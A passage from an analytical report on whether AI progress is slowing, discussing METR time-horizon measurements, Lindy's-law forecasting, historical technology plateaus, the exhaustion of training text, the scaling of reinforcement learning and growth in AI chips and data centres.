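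Extending the old exponential would have been wrong too. At a doubling every seven months, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes would have grown to about 10 hours by November 2026, a quarter of a 40-hour week. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

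### How well METR can measure the trend

METR revised its doubling times in January 2026, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. A logistic curve's growth rate can only fall, so no single logistic curve can produce this acceleration, though several overlapping ones can if a new source of progress starts to contribute before an old one fades.

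METR's estimate of the doubling time is fairly robust to errors in its human times, which are how long people take to complete each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for these errors, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual experts differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

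METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, estimating the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

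This uncertainty could hide a plateau. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that is about 13 months of progress, so one such measurement isn't enough to tell a year of further growth from none. METR rejects logistic fits for a similar reason. It has seen no slowdown, and with data from only the early part of the curve, small changes in the estimates produce very different ceilings.

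The unit of measurement is a further difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of that range in 2023, so some of the growth up to early 2025 probably required little gain in ability. Growth since then has been at lengths where difficulty rises steadily, so it can't be explained this way.

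*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so whether progress is exponential depends partly on the measure. Progress also varies by type of work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

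*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work to estimate that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times too long for real research tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations suggest. A few months of data from one company can't establish a slowdown, for the same reasons that 15 models could not. But a forecast of when "AI progress" will flatten has to specify which of these series it covers.

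### Ceilings that forecasters saw too early

Official forecasts of solar power were wrong for years in the same way as the S-curve for AI. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares solar installations with the forecasts in successive editions of the IEA's World Energy Outlook. Each edition forecast that the amount of solar power added per year would level off near its latest value or dip. Installations kept growing at the old rate, and the next edition forecast another levelling-off from a higher starting point. Alexander also cites United Nations projections of birth rates. In countries where the rate was falling steadily, the UN kept predicting that the decline was about to slow.

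US utilities made the opposite error after 1973, when they kept forecasting a return to fast growth in electricity demand for a decade after it had ended. The chip industry made the same error about clock speeds in its roadmap. Alexander collected only cases in which forecasters called an end too soon, so his cases cannot show which error is more common. But forecasters repeatedly had to raise their solar forecasts and lower their electricity forecasts, and in each case the repeated corrections in one direction were a warning sign.

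### Forecasting from a trend's age

Alexander argues that a forecaster who cannot estimate a trend's ceiling, and knows only how old the trend is, should apply Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. Even a visitor who knows nothing about geysers would think an eruption in the next hour likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, and very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago.

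The calculation treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is T years old and will last L years in all, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least another y years if this fraction is no more than T/(T + y), so

P(ends within y years) = 1 − T/(T + y) = y/(T + y)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T, the trend's age, seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22 per cent.

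This figure assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of a, the chance that a trend of age T lasts another y years is (T/(T + y))^a. Astral Codex Ten mentions the Pareto assumption and asks what it could even mean for AI. The choice of exponent greatly changes the odds for a seven-year-old trend.

| Exponent | Median time left | Average time left | Chance of ending within 2 years |
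|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 years | infinite | 12% |
| 1 | 7 years | infinite | 22% |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% |

With an exponent of 1, the median time left equals the trend's age, but the average is infinite because a few trends last an extremely long time. If Lindy's law is about the average, as Alexander's wording suggests, the exponent has to be 2 and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40 per cent.

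The starting date is just as open to choice, because the rule doesn't determine which trend is relevant. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason, in September 2024. A trend counted from then was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the same formula gives it a 55 per cent chance of ending within two years. For a trend that began in 2010, the chance is 11 per cent.

Lindy's law suits things that become less likely to end the longer they last. With an exponent of 1, a trend that has lasted T years has about a 1/T chance of ending in the coming year. An old radioactive atom is as likely to decay as a new one, and people become more likely to die as they age, so the law suits neither. Exponential growth towards a fixed limit resembles human ageing, because every doubling leaves one fewer before the limit.

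People may not encounter trends at random moments either. They write about a trend once it is large enough to attract attention, and they ask whether it will end once they can see obstacles. In both cases, the present would be later in the trend's life than the formula assumes. Survivorship has the same effect, because analysts study trends that have lasted long enough to look like trends.

Lindy's law can conflict with known limits. At 70 per cent growth a year, spending on AI would exceed today's gross world product in about nine years. With an exponent of 1, the law gives a seven-year-old trend a 44 per cent chance of lasting more than another nine years, but the chance that spending keeps growing this fast for that long is practically zero. AI capabilities have no such obvious limit, and they could keep improving by other means after spending slows.

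Alexander largely concedes the last objection in his essay. He accepts that the best forecast comes from understanding the process, and presents Lindy's law as a default for people who reject all such models. He argues that anyone who predicts an early end should either produce a model, with figures for data centre construction and algorithmic progress, or explain why their default is for the trend to continue for less time than it already has. This is a reasonable rule for debate, but it provides little support for the specific figure of 22 per cent. Lindy's law also concerns only when a trend changes, so it doesn't indicate whether AI's growth would plateau, collapse or speed up.

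### How long other technologies kept improving

Records of other technologies can help check such defaults. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examined eleven series, including the efficiency of steam power plants, the length of bridges and the speed of cars. It found 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, lasting 21 years on average. The periods of progress ranged from 5 to 78 years.

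Multiplying the averages gives about 460 years of progress interrupted by 18 plateaus, or one every 26 years. If the risk were the same each year, a trend would have about an 8 per cent chance of stopping within two years, roughly a third of Alexander's figure. But AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and it took the series from a 1981 book on innovation and its own research into sudden progress, so they are not a random sample of technologies.

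Most of these technologies also improved far more slowly than AI's inputs. A quantity that doubles every nine months would grow about 100-million-fold in 20 years. A limit stops growth at a certain level, so faster trends should reach their limits sooner. The closest comparison is the brightness of artificial light. Lasers raised the record by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and the record then went unbroken for 19 years.

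AI Impacts suggests many causes for the plateaus: physical limits, basic designs that could not be improved much further, price changes, regulation and the diversion of research during the Second World War. Falling fuel prices, for instance, would have reduced the incentive to make tractors more efficient. Progress later resumed in most of the series.

Trends can also speed up suddenly. In a separate study of 37 technological trends, AI Impacts found ten events that each brought more progress at once than another century of the previous trend would have. Growth rates changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a sudden jump. The study relied on many judgements about unreliable data, but it suggests that continued growth and a plateau are not the only possibilities.

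### Error bars instead of ceilings

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, took a more cautious approach to extrapolation. They did not look for a ceiling at all. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a constant amount each year plus a random disturbance, and asked how wrong a forecast based on past data is likely to be. In the simplest version, with m years of data, the typical error τ years ahead is

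s × √(τ + τ²/m)

where s is the typical size of a year's disturbance. The first term comes from future disturbances, which accumulate. The second comes from uncertainty about the trend itself, since a forecaster who has slightly misjudged the yearly change repeats that mistake every year.

If the disturbances are about 20 per cent a year and the forecaster has seven years of data, the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.4 two years ahead and 2.1 seven years ahead. When the forecast period is longer than the record, uncertainty about the trend causes more error than the disturbances do.

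Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies. They made forecasts from part of each historical series and compared them with the later data. The errors grew with time about as the theory predicted, and when adjusted for each technology's volatility, the errors followed roughly the same distribution. Lafond reviews a decade of work on such models in *Forecasting Technological Progress*.

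These tests support extrapolating a trend for a limited time with realistic error bars. They also help explain why a simple exponential often forecasts better in the short run than a curve with a fitted ceiling, as it did for solar power. But the method assumes that the average rate of change stays the same. It can allow for a few bad years, but it can't predict a change in that average like the one in US electricity demand after 1973. It was also built for costs, which depend on accumulated engineering experience, and may work less well for spending, which investors can stop in a single quarter.

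### When a known limit beats a fitted curve

A logistic curve fitted to the speeds of propeller aircraft could have predicted the right ceiling for propellers and still been badly wrong about the air speed record. Alexander describes three or four generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation set a record of about 3,500 km/h in 1976, which still stands. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown twice as fast in 1967, but that flight did not count because a bomber had carried the plane aloft. Alexander argues that an engineer could have calculated the limit of the last generation of engines, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next one.

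Past data can sometimes reveal a successor technology before it takes over. AI Impacts points out that rockets were improving faster than aircraft in the decades before the first intercontinental missile. Anyone who tracked both could have predicted that the time needed to send a weapon across the Atlantic would drop abruptly once rockets had the range. Ocean crossing times alone gave no sign of this drop before 1957, when the missile cut the trip from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

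Even a rough estimate of an exponential's limit is useful, because doubling the estimate delays the predicted date by only one doubling time. A quantity now at level x, growing at a continuous rate r, reaches a limit K after a time ln(K/x)/r. If it doubles every nine months, an error of a factor of two in the limit shifts the date by nine months. For AI spending that grows by 70 per cent a year, the same error would shift the date by 16 months. Finding the limit from the data alone is much harder. When a quantity is at a tenth of its limit, a 6 per cent error in a year's growth can remove any sign of the limit from the data.

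The analyst still needs to identify the right limit. A 1957 theory of superconductivity seemed to rule out the effect above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The ceramics belonged to a class of materials that the theory had not described. Borkar's warning about processor power was more successful because the limit, how much heat a chip could give off at an affordable price, applied to any design.

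A known limit is therefore most useful when it applies to every available substitute, when it can be expressed in the trend's units, and when someone has checked whether buyers would pay to overcome it. Nobody has identified such a limit for time horizons. Limits on AI's inputs are easier to assess, because analysts can estimate how much text people have written, how many chips factories can make and how much money investors can raise.

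## Which of AI's own input trends have already ended, and is data next?

Two of AI's input trends have already ended. By 2020 the compute used in the largest training runs had stopped doubling every 3.4 months, and after 2021 the parameter counts of the largest language models stopped growing rapidly. Progress continued because compute kept growing exponentially, though more slowly, and training data grew in place of parameters. Human-written text will probably run short next, within a few years. Developers are already supplementing it with reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning at run time. Both were cheap at first, but further gains from them cost more than equal gains from text used to.

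### The end of the 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (about 11.5-fold growth a year). A larger set of models from the same years gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the measurement was sound. But the series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind trained in 2017 with far more compute than was usual then. Four years later, the largest known run was about four times as big, rather than the roughly 18,000 times that the 2018 trend implied.

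The old trend then gave way to slower exponential growth, without a plateau or a collapse. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP), and training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5.8 million. That is a 1,600-fold increase in five years, or a doubling time of just under six months.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the original trend. Compute per run was growing tenfold a year and its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, which had cost roughly $10 million, a company able to spend $20 billion on one run could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend 1 per cent of GDP could keep up for five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four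 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

The trend did end within that time, but not because training became unaffordable. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, less than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, though that figure included preliminary experiments. Affordability limits how long a trend can last, and this one ended well before it reached that limit.

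Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise with Google's cloud prices, at which a petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. On the old trend, the largest run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years and suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted. They were right, and *Summary of Scaling AI*, from CSET, the same research centre at Georgetown University, later described slower growth from the start of the 2020s.

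Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on algorithms than on scaling up compute, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. Yet most of the 1,600-fold increase in compute between GPT-3 and Grok 4 came after their report. They had shown that the old growth rate could not last, but not how fast compute could continue to grow.

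A forum post written before GPT-5 came out gave a 33 per cent chance that growth in the number of chips per training run would slow sharply right after that model. The post estimated that GPT-5 would need about 250 megawatts, more than any data centre used at the time, and that the next tenfold increase would need 2.5 gigawatts of capacity, which would take years to build. Commenters replied that developers could train one model across several sites.

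OpenAI ended up using less compute for GPT-5's pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for months. Training models to reason offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. The forecast was right that physical capacity would matter, but it left out this cheaper alternative. Gigawatt sites are now under construction. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, count five at Meta alone, one of which links 27 data centres on six campuses.

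### From more parameters to more data

OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. By late 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. Developers were following the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured adding parameters over adding data. GPT-3 therefore trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

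In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues tested the opposite approach by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on almost every test. Hoffmann's group traced part of the earlier error to Kaplan's group using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made runs on less data look worse than they should have.

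Developers soon used their extra compute to train on more data. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 2024, was the same size as Chinchilla but was trained on about ten times as many tokens. Meta's largest model that year had 405 billion parameters, fewer than Megatron-Turing. Datasets grew 120-fold from GPT-3 to Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025, or about 2.6-fold a year. Parameter counts have since started to rise again, mostly in models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

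This substitution made Chinchilla more capable than Gopher for the same training compute. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

### How much human text is left

The amount of useful text on the public web is uncertain by a factor of ten. To estimate it, researchers start with all the text on the web, remove text that is too poor to train on, and multiply the rest by the number of times a model can usefully read it. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that high-quality language data would run out before 2026. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality because they assumed that roughly half of such data came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

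Two findings then raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections did, which made the stock about five times as large. Models could also be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. Together, these findings raise 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The 2024 update, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, estimates the stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate excludes private messages, which raise legal problems and are scattered across competing companies.

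The update gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how many tokens they train on per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20, the text would last until 2028 and support a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the size of Grok 4's. At five times that ratio, the text would run out in 2027, and at 100 times, in 2025.

The 2025 date has passed. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, were 12 per cent of the central estimate. If datasets keep growing 2.6-fold a year from there, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2027. At the ends of the confidence interval, they would have reached 100 trillion in mid-2026 and would reach 1,000 trillion in late 2028. New writing will hardly change these dates, since the data on the internet was growing by only about 7 per cent a year in 2024, according to Semafor's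 *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*

In the discussion under a forum post by the philosopher Toby Ord, *How well does RL scale?* (2025), one reader expected natural text to run out at training runs of 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a run on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² FLOP, so this range corresponds to about 58 trillion to 183 trillion tokens, which is below Epoch AI's central estimate. In July 2026, Kan and colleagues argued that good data is not finite, because enough demand will create new supply. That may be true of data people make to order, but demand cannot add to the text already on the web.

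Running out would not stop progress at once. Developers could go back to adding parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other symbols are constants. If D stops growing, a larger N can shrink only the middle term. Epoch AI calculated that this would yield at most the equivalent of about 100 times more compute under normal scaling, and then a plateau.

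### Repeated and synthetic data

Training on the same text more than once is the easiest substitute for new text, but the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition. Developers therefore cannot count on repetition to extend the stock by another factor of two to five.

Synthetic data is text that models write for other models to learn from. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that it reliably improved capabilities only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. In those fields a program can check the answers and discard mistakes. Elsewhere, a model trained on unchecked text may learn the errors of the model that wrote it.

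Synthetic data has become an effective way to pass abilities from one model to another. Once a leading model can produce good reasoning, developers can train a smaller one to imitate it, a method called distillation. But according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), heavily distilled models seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in other uses. The leading model also has to acquire the ability in some other way first.

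Developers can also get more out of the text they already have. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that after nine months of improvements to its model design, training method and choice of data, Meta could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If that reduction were split equally between parameters and tokens, the model would need only about a third as much text, which would offset a little over a year of growth in dataset size.

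### Tasks made to order

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks and a way to grade them, so the supply of tasks depends on what developers will pay, not on how much people have already written. The price is rising. Barber and Denain's interviewees put a typical task at $200 to $2,000, but Kan and colleagues report that leading developers now pay more than $5,000 for a good coding task. A task is useful only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, so better models need harder tasks. Mechanize, a supplier, pays its engineers over $400,000 a year and expects each to produce one good task a week, or about $8,000 in salary per task.

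Grading is another limit. A program can test code or check a number, but a legal memo or a travel plan needs a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model applies. Building good rubrics takes expert time. Kan and colleagues count three suppliers that each have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Meta has assigned about 3,000 of its own engineers to make tasks and the software environments where models attempt them.

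RL also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends most of its time generating attempts. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in RL, compared with 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. At the midpoints, RL needs twice as much chip time for the same number of calculations.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

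Pre-training compute grew about a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, but OpenAI soon retired it, Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Developers turned to reinforcement learning (RL) instead. To find out how far RL could scale, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

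Both charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of compute. When o1 used 100 times as much compute at run time, its score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The RL line is about half as steep, so a given gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20 to 80 per cent therefore takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much at run time.

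Ord checked this against the next model, o3. Across the training of o1 and o3, RL compute increased tenfold four times, and the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent. The last tenfold increase, which separates the two finished models, raised the score about as much as letting o1 reason with three times as many tokens, a factor close to the square root of ten.

Two earlier studies estimated that 100 times more training compute, roughly the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, was worth about 1,000 times more run-time compute. Matching that jump in pre-training would therefore take about a million times more RL compute, the square of 1,000.

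Scaling up RL had seemed efficient because RL started with so little compute. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 to 110. Once RL also uses 100 units, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had caught up with its pre-training compute by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from RL at other companies, after which further gains would require large increases in total compute.

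### The replies to Ord

A reader of *How well does RL scale?* found a flaw in part of Ord's explanation. Ord had pointed out that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per calculation as pre-training, since a model may get only one grade for a long attempt. But a constant inefficiency shifts the whole line sideways without making it less steep. Ord agreed, and the discussion produced a better explanation. During RL training, the answers of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If each step takes more compute than the last in this way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps, which alone would halve the slope.

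The same reader guessed that the RL factor was the pre-training factor raised to a power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. The table shows what each power means for a developer that already uses equal amounts of compute for RL and pre-training and wants the same gain that 100 times more pre-training would bring.

| How the developer gets the gain | Increase in that type of training | Increase in total training compute |
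|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100× | about 50× |
| RL, power of 1.5 | 1,000× | about 500× |
| RL, power of 2 | 10,000× | about 5,000× |
| RL, power of 3 | 1,000,000× | about 500,000× |

Even on the most favourable guess, RL takes ten times as much compute as pre-training for the same gain. The comparison leaves out skills that a model can hardly learn from text, such as using a particular piece of software. RL may be worth using for those skills however much more compute it takes.

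Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord had estimated slopes from only a few data points, and that better methods could change those slopes. In one study, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of the standard one, though at much smaller scales than o1. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's power from 3 to 1.5. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the cost.

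### What the 2026 evidence shows

Experiments in 2026 support the logarithmic pattern but not any single exchange rate. Meta reported that Muse Spark's success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that it also improved smoothly on tasks outside its training set. The improvement on those other tasks is evidence against the worry that RL only teaches models the tasks they practice. The logarithmic trend is still consistent with Ord's main assumption, because each equal gain takes more steps than the last.

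Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the line eventually bends. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with RL for 200 steps, fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the results against the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to step 350. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Afterwards, a run on mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and programming flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. The models were small and the extra training only doubled the compute, so the result is only weak evidence of where leading models will level off.

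In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for RL in two video games predicted performance at up to 100 times more compute. But the best model size did not grow steadily in one of the games, and they doubt that such laws exist for every environment.

RL also depends on what a model has already learned from text. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions before and after RL and found that training mostly changed how often the model used strategies it already had. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and only about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, found that better pre-training improved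 the later results of RL. So RL can replace some of the growth in pre-training, but it works best when pre-training improves too.

Ord's cost arithmetic has held up better than the expectation that gains from compute would soon weaken. For some developers, RL is no longer a small part of the cost of training. *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor used more compute for RL and other later training on an earlier model than had gone into its pre-training. Yet industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credited larger RL runs with major gains, and by November METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, faster than when Ord wrote. Leading developers do not publish their RL compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this progress came from more RL and how much from better tasks, better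 methods or longer reasoning.

### Paying for longer reasoning

Much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use more compute at run time. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could productively use about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord found that these longer answers accounted for most of its improvement. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for reasoning every time someone uses the model, so they can't spread that cost over more customers.

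The limit is what users will pay. In the comments on *How well does RL scale?*, Ord estimated that many people spend about $1 a day on AI. If matching the jump between two GPT models takes 1,000 times more reasoning, the same use would cost $1,000 a day, and Ord doubted that most consumers would pay more than $10. Another commenter replied that models that can finish longer tasks are worth much more, which is plausible for businesses that would otherwise pay a professional.

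Falling prices ease this limit. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability level drops 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to do the same, at about a third of the cost. Meta found that when it penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then improved further by reasoning for longer again.

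But these savings make existing capabilities cheaper, and they come partly from needing fewer tokens, so a developer cannot spend the whole saving on longer reasoning. Ord assumes that efficiency gains allow about three times as much reasoning each year at the same price. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take about four years.

### Substitution at a rising price

So far, as growth in some inputs has slowed, others have taken over, and capabilities have kept improving. Data took over from parameters, and RL and longer reasoning took over much of the growth from pre-training. The amount of human text used in training is heading for a plateau, probably by the end of the decade, but it is unlikely to collapse because developers can keep using the text they have.

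However, replacing one input with another has become more expensive. The shift from parameters to data made models cheaper. Scaling up RL then added little to total training compute until RL used nearly as much as pre-training, but that was a one-time gain. From then on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as a developer's total training compute, unless the developer takes compute from pre-training. In 2025 Epoch AI's researchers told Transformer that spending on post-training, which includes RL, could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Developers are also replacing text that people had already written for other reasons with tasks that cost thousands of dollars each.

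The replacements for human text (larger models, synthetic data, RL and longer reasoning) all take more compute, so a shortage of text makes further progress depend more on how fast compute can grow.

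## Is the growth of AI compute already slowing?

Growth in AI compute slowed sharply after 2023, when the first rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release ended, and has been fairly steady since. The computing power of newly sold chips still grows about 2.5-fold a year. The leading developers' training runs have grown faster, partly because developers took a rising share of the world's chips and ran them for longer. Both sources of extra growth will probably run out within about five years. Most physical limits affect how fast compute can grow rather than how much there can eventually be.

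### Five measures of growth

The answer depends on which compute is measured. All the figures in the table are Epoch AI's.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6× |
| | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | 2025 | 3× |
| | latest year, as of November 2026 | 2.6× |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× |
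| OpenAI's computing power | 2024 and 2025 | about 4× |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5× |

Only the slowdown in the growth of chip sales after 2023 is firmly established. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's quarterly sales grew 5.8-fold between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, from about 77,000 H100-equivalents to 450,000, but only 2.4-fold between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024. That difference is far larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, which is roughly 20 per cent either way for H100 sales in late 2023.

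But 2023 was an unusual year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and chip sales are now growing at the same rate. The slowdown therefore looks more like a return to an older trend than the start of a decline.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Something similar happened in late 2024, when sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 fell by 14 per cent in one quarter as Nvidia started selling the B200. Other suppliers' shipments can also grow in jumps. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing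 power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

Growth in the total stock of chips has slowed from 3-fold to 2.6-fold a year, but this is mostly a delayed effect of the earlier slowdown in sales. For example, if buyers add 2 units to a stock of 1 in a year, the stock triples to 3. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, buyers add 5 units the next year and 12.5 the year after, taking the stock to 8 and then 20.5. The stock's growth slows to 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold, even though sales growth stays at 2.5-fold.

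### A year without a larger data centre

The size of the largest data centre may soon seem to have plateaued. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It expects a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

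Even after that jump, Hyperion would be around 30 per cent below the 3.3-fold annual trend, which reaches about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. That is near the bottom of the 90 per cent prediction range, but it is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because the trend is based on just ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year. That range includes the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales, so the data are too uncertain to establish that the largest sites are growing faster than the industry.

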